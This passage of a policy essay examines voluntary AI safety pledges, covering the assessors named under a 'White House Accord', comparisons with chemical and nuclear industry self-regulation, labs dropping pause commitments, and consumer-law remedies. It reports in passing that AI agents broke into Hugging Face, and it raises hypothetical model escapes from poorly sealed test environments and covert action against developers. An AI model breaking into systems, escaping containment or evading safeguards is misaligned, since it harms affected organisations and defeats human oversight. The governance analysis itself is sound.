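The researchers and OpenAI disagree about whether the rules were clear. An Associated Press report on the news site KSL quotes the researchers as blaming "fear and unclear rules" and OpenAI as citing "clear policies". Both could be partly right, since a company can have a legitimate rule about secrets and an employee can break it while doing what looks like the job. Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing what information was shared and what the rule said about evaluators.

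Whoever is right, an OpenAI engineer who knows about a badly sealed test environment now has a reason to hesitate before telling METR. The terms OpenAI announced in November do little to change that. Staff at Apollo Research, one of its new outside assessors, may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee who wants to report a problem quietly is unlikely to wait for the company's approval.

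Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. A pledge could make this practice standard by stating in advance what employees may tell an evaluator, and by forbidding companies from punishing anyone who stays within those limits.

### Which auditors the signatories have named

Two of the Accord's six signatories have publicly named outside assessors and linked them to the Accord. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentioned early talks with others. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

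| Assessor | Company | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Limited redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Narrow reviews of biological risks | Needs Anthropic's permission to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to and can withhold information on grounds such as security |
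| METR | OpenAI | Assess alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse models during training and help to correct them | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

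The other four, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, appear not to have named an auditor by early December. When the Associated Press asked the signatories in early October, Google pointed to a post by its chief executive about testing and shared norms, and Meta pointed to its updated standards and work on its board. Nvidia and SpaceX did not reply. All four have until 31 December to hire an auditor, but the published milestones do not require them to disclose whom they hire.

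In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says that assessors get some of the resources its researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. But they can't read the company's internal messages, and Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four firms on OpenAI's list seem able to talk to employees. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that OpenAI had plausibly met its commitment under the Accord but had not kept Altman's promise. That seems right, mainly because the Accord requires so little.

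Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. A veto over individuals is more worrying than a security check, because a company could use it to exclude someone who had written a harsh report. OpenAI does have rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and cooling-off periods, and says that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet.

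Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, one of its choices, has revenues of around $70 billion a year and does not depend on Anthropic. But in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to sell Anthropic's models to businesses, so Accenture has an interest in those models' reputation. Short and colleagues would presumably predict that an auditor in that position would report fewer problems than one with no such partnership.

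### Proposals for independent AI auditors

Accreditation would make a separate body responsible for testing auditors' skill and independence and removing those that fall short. The United States set up such a body for financial auditors in 2002, after the Enron fraud. It is funded by fees on listed companies and brokers, and it registers and inspects the firms that audit them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveys audit systems in finance, health and the environment and concludes that AI audits are unlikely to hold anyone to account without institutions of this kind. Even with accreditation, listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

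Pooled payment closes that gap. The signatories would pay into a common fund, and an independent office would assign auditors and pay them, as in Gujarat. Cost is a weak objection. Ten full-time auditors for each of the six signatories, at a hypothetical $500,000 per auditor, would cost $30 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of training frontier models.

Finding enough auditors would be much harder. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team that small to spend most of its time keeping up with the paperwork. METR's website lists 27 technical staff. Assigning six to each of the six signatories would take 36, nine more than METR has, even if none of them did research. After OpenAI's agents broke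 into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, two METR researchers and a colleague investigated the agents. They had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Random assignment also requires more than one competent auditor, and the two companies that have named theirs both picked METR. Strict rules against hiring people who once worked for a developer would reduce the supply further.

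Audits will differ in depth for years, so labeling them by depth would help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which run from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that should hold even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Labels would stop a company from describing a two-week document review in the same words as a year of embedded work, but they would not make anyone buy a deeper audit.

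Government evaluators would have no obligations to the companies, and a legislature can give them a right of access, which they mostly lack so far. The UK's AI Security Institute is among the most experienced, but it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes a proposal by British MPs to keep the institute as a technical adviser and create a separate regulator, which could require independent verification of safety claims and stop dangerous training or releases. But a government can have its own reasons to be lenient with an industry. The Trump administration cancelled an earlier requirement for developers to share safety test results with the government, and it treats the companies' success as a national goal.

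Companies object to outsiders of every kind mainly on grounds of secrecy. To address this, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and lets only the researchers directly involved discuss an unreleased model, under a codename (METR, 2026). Anthropic evidently trusts these procedures enough to give METR an office, but it has not shown Parliament the same trust. When the MPs' committee asked for the unredacted report on research speed, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December for the reasons McCandlish had given. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that secrecy justified not publishing the material, but did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

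## Self-policing by an industry: chemicals and nuclear power compared

AI companies may not find enough outside auditors for years, but they could police each other. Two American industries tried this, each after an accident at one company damaged the others. Nuclear power companies send engineers to evaluate each other's plants and reveal the grades in front of all the chief executives. Chemical companies wrote a long list of good practices but, for more than a decade, mostly let members assess their own compliance. Nuclear plants became much more reliable, although government regulation probably deserves some of the credit. The chemical companies that joined the program cut their pollution no faster than those that didn't.

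### When a member complies, and who joins

The first section counted only one benefit of keeping a pledge, a company's share of the group's reputation. Companies usually gain something of their own as well, such as fewer breakdowns. Call everything a member gains directly by complying *d*. With *c* for the cost, *p* for the chance of detection and *s* for the penalty, as before, the member complies when

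*c* ≤ *d* + *p* × *s*.

Suppose that complying costs a company 10 a year and brings it 4 in direct benefits, and that expulsion would cost it 20. In a weak scheme, where members report on themselves, the chance of detection might be 5 per cent. Complying is then worth 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 5, which is less than it costs, so the company doesn't comply. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, complying is worth 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 14, and the company complies. Without inspectors, the penalty would have to rise to 120 to get the same result, and few trade associations can impose a loss that large on a member.

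A weak scheme also attracts companies that want protection from criticism. Suppose membership costs 3 a year and is worth 8 to a heavy polluter, because it helps in lawsuits and quiets protesters, but only 2 to a clean company with few critics. The polluter can join, change nothing and still gain 8 − 3 − 1 = 4. The clean company would lose 1 by joining, so it stays out unless it cares a great deal about the industry's reputation.

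In the strong scheme, the polluter stays out because it would lose 5 by joining and changing nothing, or 1 by joining and cleaning up. Outsiders can now learn something from the badge, and if this raises the badge's value to the clean company from 2 to 5, the clean company joins. The polluter would join and clean up only if the badge were worth more than 9 to it, which is why the oil companies' demand for certified guards in Iraq matters so much.

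### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The reputation of other chemical companies suffered too. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the American industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one company from another.

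Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, including ones on emergency planning, process safety and pollution.

The codes required companies to have programmes and specialist staff but let them set their own targets. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

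Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of the study.

Supporters thought companies might comply without formal sanctions. The association held thousands of meetings a year, where good performers could embarrass bad ones and show them how to improve. Managers might also come to believe in the codes. However, *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care for the Australian Institute of Criminology, suggested that most companies' willingness to comply may depend on coercing the minority that would otherwise free ride.

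### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox could test this because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not they belong to any programme. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

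Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, as were companies in more polluting lines of business. Large and well-known companies also joined more often, presumably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

Members did not improve faster than other companies. When King and Lenox compared members with non-members, allowing for differences such as size, members improved more slowly. When they tracked the same companies and plants over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped.

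Over the same period the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so the association could truthfully have announced a large improvement since Responsible Care began. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while other companies began improving faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted campaigners' attention to non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

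In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They tried to separate the effect of membership from the effect of the kind of company that joins. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied.

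*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the paper, uses Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey makes the company more likely to join, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing many such plants with similar plants of non-members estimates the effect of membership. The method fails if the pressure in New Jersey also affects the Louisiana plant in other ways, for instance because Dow's engineers take cleaner technology from one plant to the other. In this example, the error would make membership look more effective than it was.

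On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants of non-members. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The earlier version, which had fewer plants and a somewhat different measure, found increases of 7 to 9 per cent, and only in some of its models. But neither team, using different methods, found any sign that members had cleaned up faster.

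### Fewer accidents and calmer investors

The same two economists found that Responsible Care did much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. Matching members' plants with similar non-member plants gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100. Both estimates show fewer accidents, but the true effect could be large or modest.

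The incentive formula probably explains the contrast with pollution. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and quickly becomes public, so the direct benefit of prevention and the chance of detection are both high. Legal emissions of a toxic chemical cost the company little, and few neighbours know how much it emits. A pledge without penalties may work best where members already have strong reasons of their own to keep it and mainly need advice on how to do so.

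Responsible Care also helped the chemical industry recover some of its reputation, as companies had hoped, even though the programme's members had a pollution record no better than that of other companies, and possibly worse. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, looked at share prices after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. One company's accident hurt other chemical companies' shares, and this effect grew after Bhopal and shrank once Responsible Care had started. The programme seems to have reduced the harm to other companies' shares from members' accidents in particular, which would not be explained by investors simply forgetting Bhopal.

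### Compulsory certification

Publicity about the research put pressure on the association. The association said in a reply printed in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added outside verification of security. From 2005 every member also had to get an outside certificate. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, on the Tuck School of Business website, that the association also changed the programme's leadership and designed a way to discipline companies that did not comply.

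Two studies found no clear improvement after 2005, which suggests that self-marking was not the main problem. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after the change to third-party certification, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on their likelihood or severity.

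King was more hopeful, citing evidence that members had become more likely to run environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. But he and his colleagues published that evidence in 2005, so it can't show what compulsory certification did afterwards. A finding of no significant effect also doesn't prove that certification did nothing, because accidents are rare and emissions vary widely from year to year.

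The most likely reason for the disappointing results is that the certificate, like those for private security companies, mainly covers how a company manages its work rather than how much it pollutes. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* reported that more than 150 companies took part in 2023 and that certain emissions and injuries had fallen. As in the 1990s, such falls are little evidence of the programme's effect without a comparison with non-members.

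### The nuclear industry's inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards as well as obey stricter government ones. That December, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Barnett and King quote its founding chairman as saying "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

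The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), which wanted oil companies to copy INPO, reported that INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each nuclear site every two years. Roughly a third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more writing and reviewing the report.

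The inspectors watched people work and put operators through exercises in a control-room simulator to see whether training had changed how they responded to alarms. INPO also examined and accredited each company's training programmes every two years. A separate board can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation, and either step can lead INPO to raise the matter with the company's chief executive. Inspectors could similarly test an AI company's course on sealing test environments by asking engineers to contain a simulated escape.

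When INPO finds a serious gap, it writes an "area for improvement", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Between visits, INPO collects data from every plant, which the companies can use to compare their reactors with the rest of the industry.

Each site also received a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives (26 of them in 2011) and revealed every site's grade. Between 10 and 15 per cent of sites got a 3 or a 4. A chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting, and a 5 led to a shutdown. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

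INPO has several ways to add financial pressure to embarrassment. It sends its reports to the industry's mutual insurer, and the grades affect what companies pay for insurance. In a critical blog, Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. He adds that the companies in effect insure each other, because a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, makes them share the cost of a major accident. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their reactors.

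If a company still resists, INPO can go to the company's board of directors and, as a last step, suspend the company's membership. INPO also has the backing of the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It commits to making sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that a company hasn't reported itself. King and Lenox mention two cases in which INPO gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant. In one, the NRC ordered a shutdown.

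INPO had less authority at first. According to industry slides by Wallace, some members challenged it during its first five years. Senior executives reviewed the dispute and gave INPO more power.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American nuclear plants run better than they did in the 1980s. According to Wallace, a typical plant then produced 63 per cent of its maximum possible output. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) gives a median above 93 per cent at the end of 2024, on a similar measure that leaves out losses beyond a plant's control. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates were near their lowest ever. INPO wrote this part of the report about itself, but included less flattering facts, such as a rise in emergency shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024.

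There has also been no second accident like Three Mile Island, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. If such accidents happened once every 30 years on average, there would still be about a 21 per cent chance of none in 47 years.

Regulation is the most obvious rival explanation, since the NRC inspects the same plants and can close them. Power companies might also have improved reliability without INPO to save money. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. Researchers can't isolate INPO's effect by comparing members with non-members, as they did with chemicals, because every company with a licence joined.

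Still, INPO probably helped. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT modelling study that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". A regulator has little reason to exaggerate how well another body does part of its job, but Nieh was also citing the industry's good safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections.

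Those plans will strain the arrangement. Only one of nine start-ups in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Several of the others said they might join later, and one, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Some of the start-ups have never built a reactor and have not seen INPO save anyone money. If one of the start-ups has an accident, the older companies will suffer too.

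### Where AI companies stand

| | Chemicals in the 1990s | Nuclear power | White House Accord on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180, with many more companies outside | 22; every company with a licence | Six, with other leading developers outside |
| Shared fate | Reputation, insurance and the threat of new laws | The same, plus a share of the cost of a major accident | Reputation and the threat of new laws |
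| Detection | Members assess themselves | Regular inspections by peers and permanent staff | Auditors whom each company hires |
| Penalty | Pressure at meetings; no expulsions | Grades revealed to peers, dearer insurance, suspension | None in the text |
| Regulator | Collected emissions data but did not enforce the codes | Licenses, inspects and can close plants | A federal task force with no published power to stop a model |

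AI companies are closest to the nuclear industry in number. Six chief executives can easily meet, and a company that stopped complying would find it harder to hide among six members than among 180. But INPO covers every operating nuclear plant, while Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese AI developers have not signed the Accord. An accident at any of them would still damage the six companies that did.

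How much one AI company's accident would hurt the others is harder to judge. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, so they could help each other more easily. An AI developer might win customers from a rival whose model had just broken into a hospital's computers. But one company's failure can hurt even its fierce competitors. Barnett and King cite a study of car recalls in which General Motors' shares lost more than those of Ford or Chrysler when one of the other two recalled its cars.

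The companies could give themselves a greater stake in each other's safety by sharing the cost of damage, as nuclear companies do. If six companies split the cost equally and one company's model caused $600 million of damage, each would pay $100 million. The other five would then want to know how that company sealed its test environments. But the company at fault would also pay only a sixth of the damage, which would weaken its own reason to be careful. The arrangement would therefore need inspections, and higher contributions from companies that did badly in them.

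### What the Frontier Model Forum does

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could grow into something like INPO. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) reported that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about weaknesses in models, threats, and worrying new capabilities. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the scope with the companies' experts and lawyers. According to its *Progress Update* (2026), the agreement covers advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

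INPO runs a similar exchange and removes the plant's name before passing on a lesson. But it also inspects and grades its members, whereas the Forum's agreement only lets companies share what they choose. A company could fully comply with the agreement while leaving a third of its test environments open to the internet.

The Forum itself warns against expecting too much from the exchange. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls voluntary sharing and formal incident reporting "distinct, complementary tools" and says that a mechanism that confuses them may be too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight. The distinction makes sense because a company will describe a weakness more freely to other companies than to an authority that might punish it, but it also means that someone outside the exchange has to provide the oversight.

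Companies cooperate most readily against outsiders, which they can do without admitting faults of their own. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked attempts to steal their technology, as FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reported.

INPO asks much more of its members, because it has engineers from other companies walk through their plants looking for mistakes. If AI developers did the same, a visitor from a rival might learn how to train a better model, and would still have that knowledge after promising confidentiality. Permanent inspectors who don't work for any developer could do most of the inspecting. Engineers on loan from developers could perhaps help inspect test environments, which reveal less than training methods do.

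### What competition law allows

Rivals who agree on safety rules may also be agreeing to compete less, and American competition law limits what they can agree to. King and Lenox cite that law as one reason the chemical association was so lenient with its members. In a speech titled *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, Robert Pitofsky, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, argued that an outdated or exaggerated reading of the law should not block well-meant self-regulation, and that clear and fair procedures help prevent abuse. But he said the authorities would not accept schemes designed to "exclude innovative rivals", or bare agreements to restrict competition presented as self-regulation.

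By that standard, AI companies could probably agree on a common test for sealed environments, exchange warnings about dangerous weaknesses and pay for a joint inspector. They could probably also expel a member for breaking the rules, provided it got a fair hearing and could still do business afterwards. A joint promise to hold back all new models for six months would be much riskier, because it would limit what customers could buy, whatever the companies' motives. A standard that only the six largest developers could afford to meet would also be much riskier, as would an agreement not to sell computing power to a company that refused to sign. These are inferences from general principles, and a court might see a particular safety agreement differently.

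Self-policing is much easier for companies if someone other than their rivals imposes the penalties. King and Lenox concluded that it may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or independent certifiers. In the nuclear industry, the insurer sets premiums and the NRC orders shutdowns. An AI inspectorate could likewise report its findings and leave insurers, customers and the government to act on them.

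The BP oil spill commission gave two examples of what can happen when no regulator oversees an industry. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest American investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market, and called it "fundamentally flawed". In the second example, power companies followed their own plan for storing coal ash after political opposition had blocked government rules. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

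AI companies that copied INPO would also have to decide who sees the grades. INPO keeps them from the public because it believes plant staff speak more frankly that way. This secrecy works because the insurer reads INPO's reports and the NRC learns of serious problems. No insurer or licensing authority checks the Accord's signatories in this way, so if their grades were also secret, a company with a bad grade would answer only to the other five.

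## What happens when a promise is broken or withdrawn

A company that no longer wants to keep a voluntary promise can break it or rewrite it. Rewriting is usually safer for the company, because nobody can accuse it of breaching a promise it has openly withdrawn. Four of the largest AI developers have weakened their most demanding promise, which was to stop work on a model whose risks they couldn't control. The law does little to prevent companies from weakening their promises, but it is more useful against a company that quietly ignores a promise it hasn't withdrawn.

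### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which does not contain that promise.

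Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. And one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. On this point, Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

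The main argument for withdrawing a commitment, made in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

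This argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. If five companies sell models that can help someone build a weapon, a sixth company barely reduces the danger by holding back. But if Anthropic's own model escapes from a badly sealed test environment, the damage is just as great whether or not a rival is careless too.

Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". It still promises to delay a highly capable model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, in two situations:

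- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it can't yet argue strongly that its own is safe.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risks, and it can't yet match them.

Neither covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is probably both the likeliest situation and the most dangerous.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, set out the case against the change. Breaking the old promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, but a report that admits high risk and justifies the release anyway will cause much less trouble. A pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Other companies may now weaken their own promises without adding Anthropic's new reports. Some people lost trust in the company because they had thought the promise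 was binding. A footnote had allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic did little to correct the misunderstanding.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, and they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still wanted more unconditional promises, such as minimum spending on safety goals or board approval before the release of very capable models. These would put Anthropic at little disadvantage even if no rival copied them, so competition doesn't explain why they are missing.

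Anthropic at least withdrew the promise openly, whereas xAI removed specific limits from its framework after its Grok 4 model had exceeded them. Anthropic's policy requires the board to consult the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving changes, and requires the company to publish each new version with a record of what changed. But nobody outside Anthropic has to agree to a change, and the company put three more versions into effect by 26 May.

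### The AI Safety Index and the companies' replies

Anthropic was not the only company to retreat. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index*. The index graded nine companies on evidence from before 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The evidence came from public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

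| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't trace a grade back to the evidence, although they can do this for the yes-or-no scores that Wang and colleagues gave the White House signatories. The institute also couldn't check the companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were true.

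The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That gives Anthropic too much of the blame, because OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said in a comment on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the published policies, which leave room for such a release but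 don't say that one is planned.

All four companies had also promised in Seoul to hold back models whose risks remained intolerable. Press accounts of that promise mention no exception for when competitors are careless. A company that goes ahead with such a model because its rivals do could therefore follow its own new policy and still break the joint pledge. The Seoul signatories appointed nobody to rule on such a conflict.

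Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But they would stop only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The proposals don't specify what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

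Mistral, which came last, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises open models. Anyone can download Mistral's models, so customers can add the safety controls they need and outsiders can examine the models. This is a fair objection to some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework. In response to the previous edition, OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it tests its models rigorously and shares its safety frameworks. Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This may have lowered the grades, but anyone can check the finding on pauses by comparing the old frameworks with the new ones.

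### The 2023 pledges after the change of president

A promise can also fade because the government that obtained it leaves office. The White House commitments of 2023 were to remain in force until regulation covered the same issues, so Donald Trump's election did not end them. In November 2024, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would continue to honor the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon and others talked about working with the government but did not clearly answer the question.

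Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but this did not end the pledges, which the companies had made themselves. That March, Anthropic removed a page about the pledges from its website. After The Midas Project noticed, the company said it still stood by them. No signatory seems to have formally withdrawn.

Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas the pledge covered. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected less federal pressure on companies to act in the public interest. Both could be right, since a company can keep testing its models but stop reporting on the pledge. The White House Accord is vulnerable in the same way, because its follow-up consists of meetings with one administration's task force.

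### Broken promises under consumer law

Once a company has made a promise in public, breaking it can be illegal even if no law required the promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under a policy statement it issued in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it has three elements:

- The company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
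- It is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do, such as which product they buy.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. In 2014, for example, it charged Snapchat with falsely promising that users' messages would disappear. Snapchat settled and accepted 20 years of independent privacy monitoring.

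The same rule could apply to a safety pledge. Suppose an AI company tells business customers that an independent auditor has tested its controls, when the auditor has only read the company's policies. The statement is false, and a hospital choosing between two models might well rely on it. The FTC would have a much weaker case if the company had said it would "aim" to hold a board meeting by 31 January and then missed the date. The company may have intended to hold the meeting by then, and few customers would have chosen its model because of that pledge. A claim to have "robust" controls is also hard to disprove.

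A company that withdraws a promise openly is even harder to challenge. Once it publishes the new policy and removes the old one, it is no longer misleading new customers. Existing customers who signed long contracts because of the old promise might have a complaint, but they would have to show that the promise influenced their decision.

A deception claim also fits poorly with many of the accidents that worry people most. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the victim was not a customer who had relied on a safety pledge. Whether or not a company had made a pledge, the FTC could instead argue that its inadequate safeguards were unfair. It would need to show substantial harm to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid, and that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighed it.

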